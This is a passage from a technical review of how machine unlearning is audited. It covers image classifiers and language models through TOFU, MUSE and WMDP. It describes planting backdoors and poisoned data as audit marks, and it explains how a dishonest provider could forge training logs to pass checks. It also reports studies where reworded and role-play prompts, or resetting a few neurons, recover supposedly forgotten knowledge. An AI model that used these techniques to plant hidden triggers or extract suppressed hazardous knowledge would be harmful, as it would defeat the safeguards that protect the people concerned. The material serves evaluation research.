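| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.080 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.083 | 0.098 |

Pseudo-labelling trains the model to give each forgotten image its most likely label among the remaining classes, and DUCK moves the image's features towards the nearest wrong class. Both achieved excellent accuracy scores, but the features of the models they produced were hardly closer to the retrained model's than the original model's were. SalUn and gradient ascent reduced retain accuracy to below 20%. All nine methods produced models whose features were more similar to the original model's than to the retrained model's.

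That last result is weaker evidence of poor unlearning than it seems. An unlearned model starts from the original's weights, while the retrained model starts from new random ones, so even very good unlearning might leave a model closer to the original than to the retrained model. Kim and colleagues compared the retrained model with itself, which gave it a similarity of 1. A fairer target is the similarity between two models retrained with different seeds.

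In 2026, Yong and colleagues retrained ten ResNet-18s without one CIFAR-10 class and compared every pair. On the forgotten class, CKA ranged from about 0.78 to 0.84. An eleventh retrained model, held back as a check, averaged 0.80. The original model averaged 0.58, and all seven unlearning methods fell outside the range. On the retained classes, the original was within the retrained models' range, so a different seed alone doesn't explain its low score on the forgotten class.

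A score outside the range shows that a model differs from retrained ones, but not that it remembers anything. The lowest scores came from models whose features had changed too much. *Erase at the Core* (2026) treats lower CKA with the original model as stronger forgetting, but low CKA can also mean that the features changed too much. In Kim and colleagues' random-class experiment, the retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.88, so a method that pushed CKA towards zero would move it away from the retrained model's value.

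That high similarity also makes random classes a weak test, because leaving the model unchanged scores almost as well as retraining it. Kim and colleagues therefore also removed the ImageNet classes most like those in the dataset used for testing. As they increased the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, the accuracy scores of pseudo-labelling and DUCK stayed high, but the features of the resulting models matched the retrained model's less and less.

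Calculating the feature measures took 38 seconds, compared with about 17 minutes for the accuracies. Both require a retrained model, which took 78 hours to train.

### How quickly a model relearns

If a model still contains traces of the forget set, it should relearn that data faster than a model that never trained on it. Golatkar and colleagues counted how many passes over the forgotten data a model needed before its error fell below a threshold. Models made to forget a whole class by gradient ascent or random relabelling had done well on accuracy, but they relearned the data very quickly.

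The number of passes means little by itself, because it depends on the learning rate. At a low rate, a retrained model might need 40 passes and an unlearned one 20. At a much higher rate, both might finish during the first pass. A threshold that is too easy to reach can also hide the difference. *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) first used the original model's error as the threshold, but most methods reached it within one pass, so the test could not distinguish them.

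*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) reduces this dependence by running 100 passes at several learning rates and adding up the error after each pass. The total also distinguishes a model that recovers immediately from one that recovers slowly. But the paper's unlearning method is designed to maximise the relearning delay, and a model that relearns more slowly than a retrained one has not forgotten better. It may be damaged, or the developer may have made it resistant to relearning.

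The auditor therefore has to run the relearning test on retrained models too, under identical settings. Yong and colleagues fine-tuned each model on five images of the forgotten class until it correctly classified 90% of that class's test images. The table shows the results alongside those of their other two tests.

| Model | CKA with retrained, forgotten class | Recovered by a new last layer (%) | Passes to relearn | Runs that relearned | Accuracy on other classes afterwards (%) |
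|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.78–0.84 | 45 | 44–48 | 7 of 10 | 36–58 |
| SSD | 0.60 | 70 | 25–35 | 3 of 3 | 79–83 |
| POUR-D | 0.63 | 70 | 15–16 | 2 of 3 | 77–78 |
| SCRUB | 0.52 | 46 | 4–5 | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Amnesiac | 0.09 | 75 | – | 0 of 3 | – |

All four unlearned models had almost 0% accuracy on the forgotten class before relearning. SSD and POUR-D, a method that works on features directly, failed all three tests. Their models relearned the class faster than any retrained model did and lost less of their other knowledge.

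SCRUB relearned the forgotten class in the fewest passes, but its accuracy on the other classes fell to zero. It probably reached 90% so quickly by labelling everything as the forgotten class. An auditor who recorded only the number of passes would have wrongly concluded that the model still remembered the class well.

The tests also give conflicting results. SCRUB matches retraining when it is given a new last layer, but not on CKA. Amnesiac, which relabels the forgotten images, never relearned the class within the limit, although a new last layer could recover 75% of it. Passing one of these tests is therefore weak evidence of forgetting, and auditors should check for general damage before treating a failure as evidence that the model still remembers.

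### One class or one person

Almost all of this evidence comes from removing whole classes. Class removal fits a face-recognition model in which each person is a class, and Golatkar and colleagues tested it on celebrities' faces. But if a person's photographs are spread across classes that stay in use, a new last layer will label most of them correctly whether or not the model trained on them.

Jeon and colleagues adapted the IDI to random forgetting by measuring how well the features of forgotten images predict their actual classes. The original model's features should predict them better than the retrained model's, because the original model trained on those images with their labels. The IDI is still one figure for the whole forget set, so it could hide one person's exposure. CKA is even less suitable, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that removing a single example would hardly change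 it. For an individual's request, per-example membership tests are still better evidence.

### When internal traces matter

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can do what the auditor does, such as training a new last layer in minutes or fine-tuning the model on a few images. They might also restore the data's influence by accident. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* cites work in which fine-tuning image generators on seemingly unrelated images brought back erased concepts. Relearning is a concern for language models too. Head distillation would not protect against any of this.

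Internal traces matter less if people can only see the model's outputs. *Forgetting Outside the Box* (2020), a follow-up by Golatkar's group, calculated upper limits on how much an attacker could learn about the forget set. For models of the same accuracy, the limit was much lower for an attacker with one query than for one with the weights. Queries with the forgotten images revealed more than queries with other images. The paper leaves open whether an attacker with unlimited queries could eventually learn as much as one with the weights.

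The auditor should therefore ask what access people have now and what they might have later. A company that sells only predictions today may release the weights next year, or reuse the network as the starting point for another product. Some services return features or let customers fine-tune the model, and those customers can run some of these tests themselves. If none of this applies, a model that passes strong output tests but fails the internal ones may be safe enough to keep in service. The developer still shouldn't claim it is equivalent to a retrained model.

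## Auditing a provider who may not be honest

Most of the tests described so far need an auditor who can train models on the developer's data. Someone who has asked a company to delete their photographs usually has only the model's answers and the company's word. The company has reasons to skip the work, since retraining takes a lot of compute and could make the model less accurate. An outsider can get better evidence by marking some data before the company trains on it, or by requiring the company to show what it ran.

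### Planting a mark before training

Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, turned marked data into a statistical test, now known as Athena. The mark is a *backdoor*, a small pattern that makes the model give a particular label whenever the pattern appears. On CIFAR-10, the test works like this:

1. Before handing over their images, the user chooses four random pixel values and a target label, such as "truck". In half of the images, they set those values to the maximum and change the label to "truck".
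2. After the company has trained its model, the user adds the pattern to new images and measures how often the model answers "truck". This rate is p.
3. The user repeats the measurement with a random pattern that the model has never trained on. This rate, q, shows what to expect once the data is gone.
4. The user asks for deletion, sends n new marked images and counts the "truck" answers. If there are too many, they accuse the company of keeping the data.

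The queries should be anonymous, so that the company can't treat this user differently from anyone else.

If the answers are independent, a model that kept the data gives exactly k "truck" answers with probability:

P(k) = n! / (k! × (n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

For a model without the data, q replaces p. Suppose p is 0.8, q is 0.1, and the user sends five images and makes an accusation if three or more come back as "truck":

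| "Truck" answers | Company deleted the data (%) | Company kept the data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 (no accusation) | 99.1 | 5.8 |
| 3–5 (accusation) | 0.9 | 94.2 |

More queries reduce both kinds of error. Sommer and colleagues used 30 queries and allowed false accusations 0.1% of the time. They also tested the audit against a company that tries to defeat it with Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for backdoors and retrains the model to ignore them. "Missed" is the calculated probability of not accusing a company that kept the data.

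| Dataset | p (%) | q (%) | Missed | p with defence (%) | Missed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7 | 7.8 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 75.9 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 95.6 | 11.0 | 3 × 10⁻²² | 66.6 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| AG News (news articles) | 95.6 | 26.5 | 7 × 10⁻¹² | – | – |

These tiny probabilities assume that every user has the average p and q, but these vary between users. On CIFAR-10, a single user had a 3.8% chance of wrongly concluding that the company had complied, and pooling the results of three users reduced this to below 0.001%. Some patterns also worked on models that had never trained on them, probably because another user had chosen a similar pattern and the same label. This could lead a user to falsely accuse the company of not complying, but using several patterns makes that less likely.

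A high success rate after a claimed deletion is strong evidence that the company kept the data's influence, but a low rate is much weaker evidence of deletion. A defence against backdoors or later training on other data could have erased the mark while the model kept the rest of what it learned from the user. The experiments also used data the model had never trained on to stand in for deleted data, so they don't show how the test performs after approximate unlearning.

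Athena can't help someone whose photographs a company has already collected, because users have to alter their data beforehand. It also needs at least a few tens of examples per user. A regulator could get around both problems by submitting marked data through its own test accounts, but this would show only how the company treats those accounts.

### Can unlearning remove poisoned data?

An auditor with more access can use planted data to test the unlearning method itself. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) corrupt a small part of the training data, train a model and measure the damage. They then use the unlearning method to try to remove all the corrupted examples, and measure again. A model retrained without those examples would show no effect from them. Yoon and colleagues consider this kind of test especially informative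 because it measures whether the data still affects the model's behaviour, not just whether the model repeats it.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and on GPT-2, a small language model, with film reviews. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute. None removed every type of poison.

One type lowers the model's accuracy on everything. These are the test accuracies with 1,250 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, or 2.5% of the training data:

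| Model | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Poisoned, before unlearning | 69.62 |
| Retrained without the poison | 89.24 |
| Fine-tuning | 86.69 |
| SCRUB | 84.15 |
| CF-k (fine-tunes the last layers) | 63.80 |
| EU-k (retrains the last layers from scratch) | 43.26 |
| Gradient ascent | 10 |

Fine-tuning recovered most of the accuracy lost to the accuracy-lowering poison, but it usually failed against targeted poison, which makes the model mislabel a few chosen images. According to the paper's text, SCRUB completely fails against the accuracy-lowering poison, yet by these figures it recovered about three quarters of the loss. Success also depended on the task, as gradient ascent reduced the effects of targeted poison on the image classifier but not on GPT-2.

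#### A mark made of noise

Pawelczyk and colleagues also designed a poison that does no visible harm. They add random noise to some training images, leave the labels alone and keep a record of the noise. A model trained on a noisy image becomes slightly sensitive to that particular noise. To detect this, the auditor takes the original clean image and calculates the gradient g, the direction in which changing the image would increase the model's error fastest. The score compares g with the recorded noise ξ, which has standard deviation s:

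score = ⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s × ‖g‖)

For noise that the model never trained on, the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores for the forgotten images average more than 0, a trace remains.

The trace can be faint in each image but clear across the group. If the forgotten images have an average score of 0.2, a threshold that flags 1% of unused noise would flag only 1.7% of them. But the average of 750 scores has a standard deviation of 0.037, so 0.2 is more than five standard deviations above zero. This is why the test needs one trained model, while U-LiRA needs hundreds. The test does require white-box access, because the auditor has to calculate gradients.

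Most of the eight methods looked successful on a standard membership test, but the noise test found traces after all of them. But the membership test was a population attack, so the comparison doesn't show that the noise test is better than a strong per-example attack.

#### How far the result generalises

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison is hard to remove because it moves the weights further than ordinary data does, and in a direction that training on clean data doesn't reverse. Their evidence comes from linear models, including one built on ResNet-18 features, so it is only suggestive for whole networks. If they are right, poison is harder to unlearn than ordinary photographs, so failing the test wouldn't show that a method leaves traces of an ordinary customer's data. It would still refute a claim that the method matches retraining on every forget set.

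Later results are mixed. In *MUBox* (2025), most methods neutralised a simple backdoor, but results with deliberately wrong labels were inconsistent. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) found that, even without poisoning, unlearned models recognised slightly altered versions of forgotten examples more often than retrained models did.

A model can also lose a planted behaviour without matching a retrained one. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* tested cases where developers have found only some of the manipulated data. Retraining failed to remove the harm even when they had found 80% of the data, but SSD removed a simple backdoor when they had found only 10%. This is useful for repairing a model, but it means that SSD can erase a backdoor that a model retrained without the same examples would keep. In an audit, the backdoor's absence is therefore weak evidence of equivalence to retraining.

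### Providers can pass both kinds of check

A verifier can ask the provider for a record of its retraining and recompute the steps, instead of planting data. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest provider can pass both backdoor and reproduction checks while its model keeps information from the data it was supposed to forget. This holds even for the strictest reproduction check, which allows no numerical error.

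Zhang and colleagues prove that the provider can pass the strict reproduction check, but for the backdoor check they prove only that the provider is less likely to be caught. They also prove that the resulting model can still fit the whole original dataset well. An honestly retrained model might do that too if the deleted records resemble the others, so this proof alone doesn't show that anyone could recover a particular person's record. Still, these results mean that passing either check, or both, doesn't prove deletion.

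### Why weights alone cannot prove deletion

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, had already given a more general reason for doubt. Their argument runs:

1. Training on different data can produce the same weights, or weights so close that a verifier can't tell them apart.
2. The weights therefore can't prove that the company did not use a particular record.
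3. A log of the training steps can't prove it either, because the same steps could have come from other data.
4. A claim of unlearning must therefore rest on the procedure the company followed, and outsiders must be able to check that procedure.

#### Can different data give the same weights?

Each training step updates the model using the average of the changes computed from a batch of examples. In a model with a single weight, two examples that give changes of 1 and 5 produce the same step as two that give 2 and 4, because both pairs average 3.

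Real models have far more weights, but large batches make near-matches more likely because their averages vary less. If σ² is the total variance of the changes suggested by single examples, the probability that the average for a batch of b random examples is at least t away from the overall average is at most σ²/(b × t²). With σ² at 1 and t at 0.1, this bound is 10% for a batch of 1,000 and 1% for a batch of 10,000. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that, if a verifier tolerates any error above zero, there are datasets with no examples in common that could have produced the same log. The proof assumes that the company can choose the batch size and collect as much data as it likes.

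*Forging* means claiming that a training step used data other than what it really used. Thudi and colleagues tested it on LeNet5, a very small network, with handwritten digits. The errors were below 10⁻⁴ per step, and about 10⁻⁶ with batches of 1,000.

Whether an error of 10⁻⁶ is small depends on how closely an honest company's steps can be reproduced. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*. Recomputing an honest step for a similar network gave errors of about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of graphics card and 10⁻⁷ on a different one. At the usual numerical precision, forging that replaced a whole batch gave errors at least 10,000 times the largest honest ones, so a verifier who knows the normal error would notice the forgery.

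Forging a single example in a large batch was harder to detect. The forgery errors ranged from about the same size as honest ones, in low-precision training, to nearly 100,000 times larger. Setting the limit is also difficult because honest errors reached 10⁻⁶ in one of the hardware comparisons, so a limit of 10⁻⁸ would have rejected an honest company. Raising the limit to 10⁻⁶ would allow errors as large as those Thudi and colleagues got with big batches.

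*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which a training step cannot be forged, because no other data could have produced it exactly. Every saved model checked in its experiments met these conditions. Baluta suggests that courts could use such a test in copyright disputes over training data, but Suliman and colleagues object that requiring exact reproduction is unrealistic when the original hardware is no longer available.

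In *The Measure of Deception*, Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) bound how much of the space of possible data could match a given step to within an error of t. Under certain assumptions, this volume shrinks at least as fast as t^((d − r)/2), where d is the number of values in each example and r depends on the model. If d − r is 10, reducing t from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the bound 100,000 times smaller. Forged data would therefore have to be unusual, and they suggest that statistical tests on the claimed batches could expose it. That is plausible, but a small volume doesn't make forging impossible, because a dishonest company would not pick data at random.

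Published forging methods are therefore easier to detect than Thudi and colleagues' experiment suggested, and an informed verifier with the right hardware can reject many forged logs. But this doesn't make reproduction checks reliable in general, because Zhang and colleagues' result does not depend on numerical error.

#### What follows for weights and logs

Most of these objections do not change the conclusion about weights. A membership test on the weights may show that a company used someone's record, but no property of a single set of weights can prove that the company did not use it.

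Logs are somewhat stronger evidence than Thudi and colleagues allow. They discuss a *proof of learning*, a log of saved models, batches and settings that lets a verifier repeat selected training steps. It was designed to expose people who steal a finished model and can't reconstruct its training. A company that falsely claims to have unlearned data has the complete original log, which makes deception easier, but recomputing steps can still catch carelessness and crude fraud.

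#### Does this make approximate unlearning meaningless?

Thudi and colleagues go further and call approximate unlearning ill-defined. They argue that if training on the retain set alone could also have produced the original weights, a company could leave the model unchanged and claim to have unlearned the data.

That objection works against a definition based on one set of weights, but not against the statistical definition, which compares the distributions of models that unlearning and retraining produce. Judging whether a coin is fair takes many tosses, because a single toss is weak evidence. Similarly, a single original model might look like a possible result of retraining, even though original models as a group are easy to distinguish from retrained ones, as they were on Zhao and colleagues' hard forget set.

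Thudi and colleagues reply that a company could choose its batches so that even the distributions match. But choosing batches this way changes the reference procedure. If the auditor fixes the retraining procedure in advance and draws the batches at random, the comparison still has a clear meaning.

The statistical definition can't replace procedural evidence, though. Audits like the one by Sarmasarkar and colleagues evaluate a method, so someone must still confirm that the company used the same code on its real model. Certified methods need the same check, since a proof about an algorithm doesn't apply if the company ran a different one.

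### What evidence a company could offer

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | The recorded steps are consistent with the listed data | Whether the company actually used that data |
| Verifiable computation | The company ran a specified program on specified data | How it chose the data, and whether other copies exist |
| Sharded retraining | Only the models trained on the deleted record need replacing | Whether the record also appears in other shards |
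| Supervised access | The auditor ran or watched the procedure | What happens on other systems or after the auditor leaves |

Verifiable computation uses cryptographic proofs or secure processors to show that a computer ran a particular program correctly. A zero-knowledge proof can do this without revealing the data or the model. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies these proofs to unlearning and adds protections against two published forging methods.

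Thudi and colleagues see verifiable computation as promising but incomplete. A provider can calculate correctly on misleadingly chosen data, so the verifier also needs rules about where the data came from. Sommer and colleagues are more sceptical, citing the extra computation, the need for trusted parties and repeated attacks on secure hardware. They also worry that many schemes would expose the provider's model, though zero-knowledge proofs are meant to avoid that.

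Sharded retraining, as in SISA, reduces how much training the auditor has to check. If a record is in only one of 20 equal shards, the auditor has to verify about a twentieth of the training. The company must show which shard contained the record, ideally from an assignment it made before the deletion request, and the auditor should search the other shards for copies. A log of the retrained shard has the same weaknesses as any other log, so sharding works best alongside supervision or verifiable computation.

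Even honest retraining may not protect a deleted record if people decide what to delete after seeing the published model. Suppose Bob asks for deletion only if the model reveals something about Alice. If Alice later has her own record deleted, Bob's absence from the data still reveals information about her. *Forget Unlearning* shows that such requests make records depend on one another. According to the paper, methods that save partial computations can also leak deleted information over several releases. Auditors should consider this risk with SISA, which stores partly trained models.

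An auditor with supervised access can work inside the company and compare the retraining data with the deletion request. They can also set the random seed and run the retraining, or at least recompute steps that the company couldn't predict. A digital fingerprint then lets them check that the company is serving the resulting weights. Supervised access is probably the strongest practical option, because it also lets the auditor plant data and train reference models. Thudi and colleagues note that most users could not afford to verify training themselves, and suggest that a trusted regulator could do it for them.

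### What regulators ask for

European regulators have asked for documentation and resistance to attacks but have not asked for a particular unlearning test. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed AI models in Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024). It says a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting that data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. Authorities decide case by case and must consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

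The evidence authorities can examine includes the model's design, audit reports and the results of attacks such as membership inference and reconstruction of training data. If the documents don't show that the developer took effective measures, an authority can conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which makes sense when outsiders can find failures more easily than they can confirm deletion.

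The Board's standard for anonymity is different from equivalence to retraining, so an auditor has to report on each separately. A model that differs from a retrained one could still meet the Board's standard if nobody can extract personal data from it, while a retrained model could fail because it reveals information about other people. The opinion also allows authorities to order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if proportionate, the model itself.

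In February 2025, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, published more detailed recommendations on individual requests. When a model contains personal data, the CNIL favours retraining if the developer still has the training data and the effort is not disproportionate. Otherwise, it accepts measures such as output filters if they are effective. A filter only suppresses the information, so a company that relies on one should not tell the user that it has removed their data from the model.

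## Auditing language models that cannot be retrained

The CNIL favours retraining unless the effort is disproportionate, as it usually is for a large language model. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls retraining computationally infeasible for modern language models. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, many of which have the same faults as forget and retain accuracy.

### What replaces accuracy

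An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Papers usually measure what it remembers of the forget set with one of these:

- Question answering counts correct answers to questions about the forgotten material. WMDP, a popular benchmark, uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
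- Text overlap compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The usual score, ROUGE-L, looks for the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order.
- Answer probability is the probability that the model gives to the reference answer, adjusted for length. If P is the probability of the whole answer and n is its number of tokens (words or parts of words), the adjusted figure is P^(1/n).

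Overlap can be high even when the fact is wrong. If the reference answer is "Ana Ruiz was born in Lima" and the model writes "Ana Ruiz was born in Oslo", five of the six words match. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) measured overlap on questions about fictional authors. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before it had trained on any of the answers and 0.98 afterwards. Unlearning should therefore not aim for zero overlap, just as it should not aim for chance-level accuracy in an image classifier.

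Overlap can also be low when the model still reveals the fact. In an example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), the question was which language an author writes in. Unlearning cut the probability of the reference answer from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap from 1.00 to 0.20, but the reply still contained the word "English".

Most benchmark scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most likely next token, but users often get randomly sampled answers. *Leak@k*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that sampling brings back supposedly forgotten information with almost all existing unlearning methods. If 5% of sampled answers reveal a fact, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing it at least once.

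### Adding known data to get a reference

Some benchmarks avoid full retraining by adding the forget set only during fine-tuning. Researchers start with a language model that was never trained on the data, then fine-tune one copy on both the forget and retain sets and another on the retain set only. The first copy serves as the original model and the second as the retrained one. This is the late-stage substitute that Yoon and colleagues recommend, but without the risk that earlier training included the same data.

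For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Their first attempt was too uniform. Most of the authors were born in the 1970s, and words such as "echoes" and "whispers" recurred in their book titles. For the final version, the researchers specified each author's birthplace, genre, parents' occupations and other details in advance. The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data).

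The result applies to a method, not to a company's deployed model. Yu and colleagues found that the order of training affects unlearning, so facts from fine-tuning may be easier or harder to remove than facts from the much longer pretraining stage.

### How TOFU calculates forget quality

TOFU's main measure, *forget quality*, compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

1. For each question about a forgotten author, the evaluator takes a paraphrase of the correct answer and five wrong answers with similar wording. If the correct answer names historical fiction as the author's genre, a wrong one might name romance.
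2. The evaluator calculates each answer's length-adjusted probability and divides the average for the wrong answers by the figure for the paraphrase. The result is the *truth ratio*.
3. Repeating this for every question gives one set of truth ratios for the unlearned model and another for the retrained model.
4. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. If F_u(x) and F_r(x) are the shares of each model's truth ratios that are at most x, the gap is D = max |F_u(x) − F_r(x)|.
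5. The test converts D into a p-value, which is the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution. This p-value is the forget quality.

Suppose a model gives the paraphrased correct answer a probability of 0.60 and the wrong answers an average of 0.15. The truth ratio is 0.15/0.60 = 0.25, so the model rates the correct answer as clearly more likely. A model with no information about the author might give both 0.30, for a ratio of 1. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

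Their four baseline methods did badly, never raising forget quality above 0.01 when Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors. Scores may not be directly comparable across papers, because Cho and colleagues describe forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, and on that scale 0.01 would be −2.

#### Why a high p-value does not prove removal

A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ, but a high one means only that the test did not detect a difference. With few questions, the test can miss large differences. The smallest TOFU forget set has 40 questions, so the two distributions can be 30 percentage points apart and still have a p-value above 0.05. With 400 questions, they can be up to about 9.5 points apart.

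A few complete leaks barely change the test's result. If an unlearned model matches the retrained one on 37 of 40 questions and reveals the answers to the other three, the distributions can't differ by more than 7.5 percentage points, and the p-value will be above 0.999.

The test also ignores which truth ratio belongs to which question, so if an unlearned model retains facts about one author and over-forgets another, the two errors could cancel out, as they can with forget accuracy.

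Maini and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with Phi-1.5, a much smaller model from another company, after training both on the same retain set. On that set, the test gave a p-value of 0.90. They present this as evidence that models with the same training data have similar truth ratios, as a good measure should show. But it also means that the test can fail to distinguish two very different networks.

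Cho and colleagues found that forget quality depends heavily on whether the evaluator uses the original answers or paraphrases. Damaging the model can also raise forget quality. In the original TOFU experiments, the models that had high forget quality on the larger forget sets were no longer usable. An auditor should therefore also report model utility, and compare a second retrained model with the first to see what score perfect unlearning would get.

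### Privacy leakage in MUSE

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text. It uses BBC news articles published after the tested model's release, and the Harry Potter books with a model that had not trained on them. It measures whether the model can continue a passage it was meant to forget word for word, and whether it can answer questions about the content. Both scores are based on text overlap.

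They also run a membership test called Min-K% Prob, which looks at the least likely tokens in a passage. A passage that the model trained on should contain fewer surprises. The test's AUC here is the chance that a forgotten passage looks less like training data than an unseen one. The leakage measure compares the unlearned model's AUC with the retrained model's:

PrivLeak = (AUC_unlearned − AUC_retrained) / AUC_retrained

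A negative PrivLeak means that the passages can still be identified as training data, and a positive one means over-forgetting. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47 and the original's was almost zero, so the original's PrivLeak was nearly −100%. Lee and colleagues accept values between −5% and 5%.

NPO, the other method in the table, reduces the probability of forget-set text relative to the original model.

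| Model (news articles) | Word-for-word overlap | Answers about forgotten articles | PrivLeak (%) | Answers about retained articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 108.1 | 27.3 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.4 | 0.0 |
| NPO, kept close to the original on the retain set | 26.9 | 49.0 | −95.8 | 45.4 |

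Lee and colleagues present lower overlap as better and describe most methods as effective at removing memorised text. By that standard, gradient ascent and NPO beat the retrained model, but the models they produce no longer answer questions about anything. Plain gradient ascent also comes within 0.2 points of passing the privacy test, because a model that badly damaged responds to forgotten and unseen articles in much the same way.

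Adding retain-set training brings the score for answers about forgotten articles to within about two points of the retrained model's score. But the resulting PrivLeak of 108.1% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.98, so almost anyone running the test could identify the forgotten articles.

PrivLeak also has weaknesses. It requires a retrained model, and *EvoMU* (2026) warns that Min-K% Prob can vary a lot depending on which passages are randomly sampled.

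### Membership tests on pretraining data

Deletion requests will often concern text from pretraining, where membership in the training data is much harder to detect. A large model trains on very many documents and may use each only once or a few times, so any single document has little effect on it. Quotations and near-copies in other training documents make detection harder still, because a model can assign a passage high probability without having trained on the document named in the request.

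A score well above 50% can also be misleading. Suppose an auditor compares a magazine's articles from 2023, which were in the training data, with its articles from 2025, which were not. The newer articles mention people and events that are absent from the training data, so the model predicts their text less accurately. A test could therefore separate the two groups perfectly by date without detecting membership in the training data. The same problem arises if the forgotten books are famous novels and the unseen ones are obscure.

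The comparison is unfair if a classifier using only the text, without querying the model, can tell the groups apart. The best solution is to set aside a random part of each source before training, as Lee and colleagues did with the news articles. A developer can do this for future models but not for a model already in use.

Newer tests help only partly. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) found that Min-K% Prob was very good at distinguishing models that had trained on TOFU's forgotten authors from models that had not, with an AUC of 0.93. Its successor, Min-K%++, scored 0.81. But both TOFU and the PaLM 2 experiment in which U-LiRA performed well used repeated fine-tuning on a small dataset, so neither result shows that these tests work on a document from pretraining. As with image classifiers, an auditor should first confirm that the test can detect the document in the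 original model.

### Changing the question

Many papers evaluate language-model unlearning with a fixed list of questions. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers from that year and found that 82% used separate forget and retain questions. The TOFU and WMDP benchmarks alone appeared in 31%.

Thaker and colleagues then made small changes to popular benchmarks. They used only ordinary questions on the same topic, without optimised prompts, nonsense strings or other languages. Some changes still revealed information that the models had supposedly forgotten, and others made the models perform far worse on retained knowledge than they had on the original benchmark.

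Questions that involve both the forget and retain sets were a particular problem. Suppose a model must forget author A and remember author B, and a user asks where each was born. A method that only recognises questions about A may refuse to answer at all, or answer both parts. It could still get a perfect score on a benchmark that never asks about A and B together.

Some developers also tune their methods on the same questions used to evaluate them, which is easy when a benchmark has no separate test questions. An auditor should write new questions after the developer has finished, including some that mix forgotten and retained information.

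#### Letters or full answers

The answer format can also change an audit's result. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a study that Anthropic published on 25 November 2026. The researchers tested 23 unlearned models on WMDP's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on more than half of the questions that the models had answered correctly before unlearning.

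Some unlearning methods seem to work by disrupting the model's internal calculations when it reads cybersecurity text. Others, including gradient ascent and NPO, suppress the answer in the last few layers. In several models, resetting a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some correct answers rank first again. So few neurons are unlikely to contain the facts themselves, which suggests that the knowledge was still elsewhere in the network.

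*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a difference in the opposite direction on WMDP's biology questions. After fine-tuning to restore the knowledge, unlearned models regained their original accuracy when choosing letters, but often not when the evaluators compared full answers. Neither format is always stricter, so an audit should use both, as well as free-form answers.

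### The Microsoft study

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), described in a Microsoft Research blog post of 30 November 2026, tests whether strategic prompts can recover forgotten facts. It fine-tunes Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, on TOFU and then applies several unlearning methods. These include SimNPO, a simpler version of NPO; AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers; and RMU, which redirects the model's internal features.

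The recovery test required the model to forget two authors. A second language model wrote and revised prompts in eight styles, including rewording and role-play. A third model scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality, two authors | Recovery rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5 |
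| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 |

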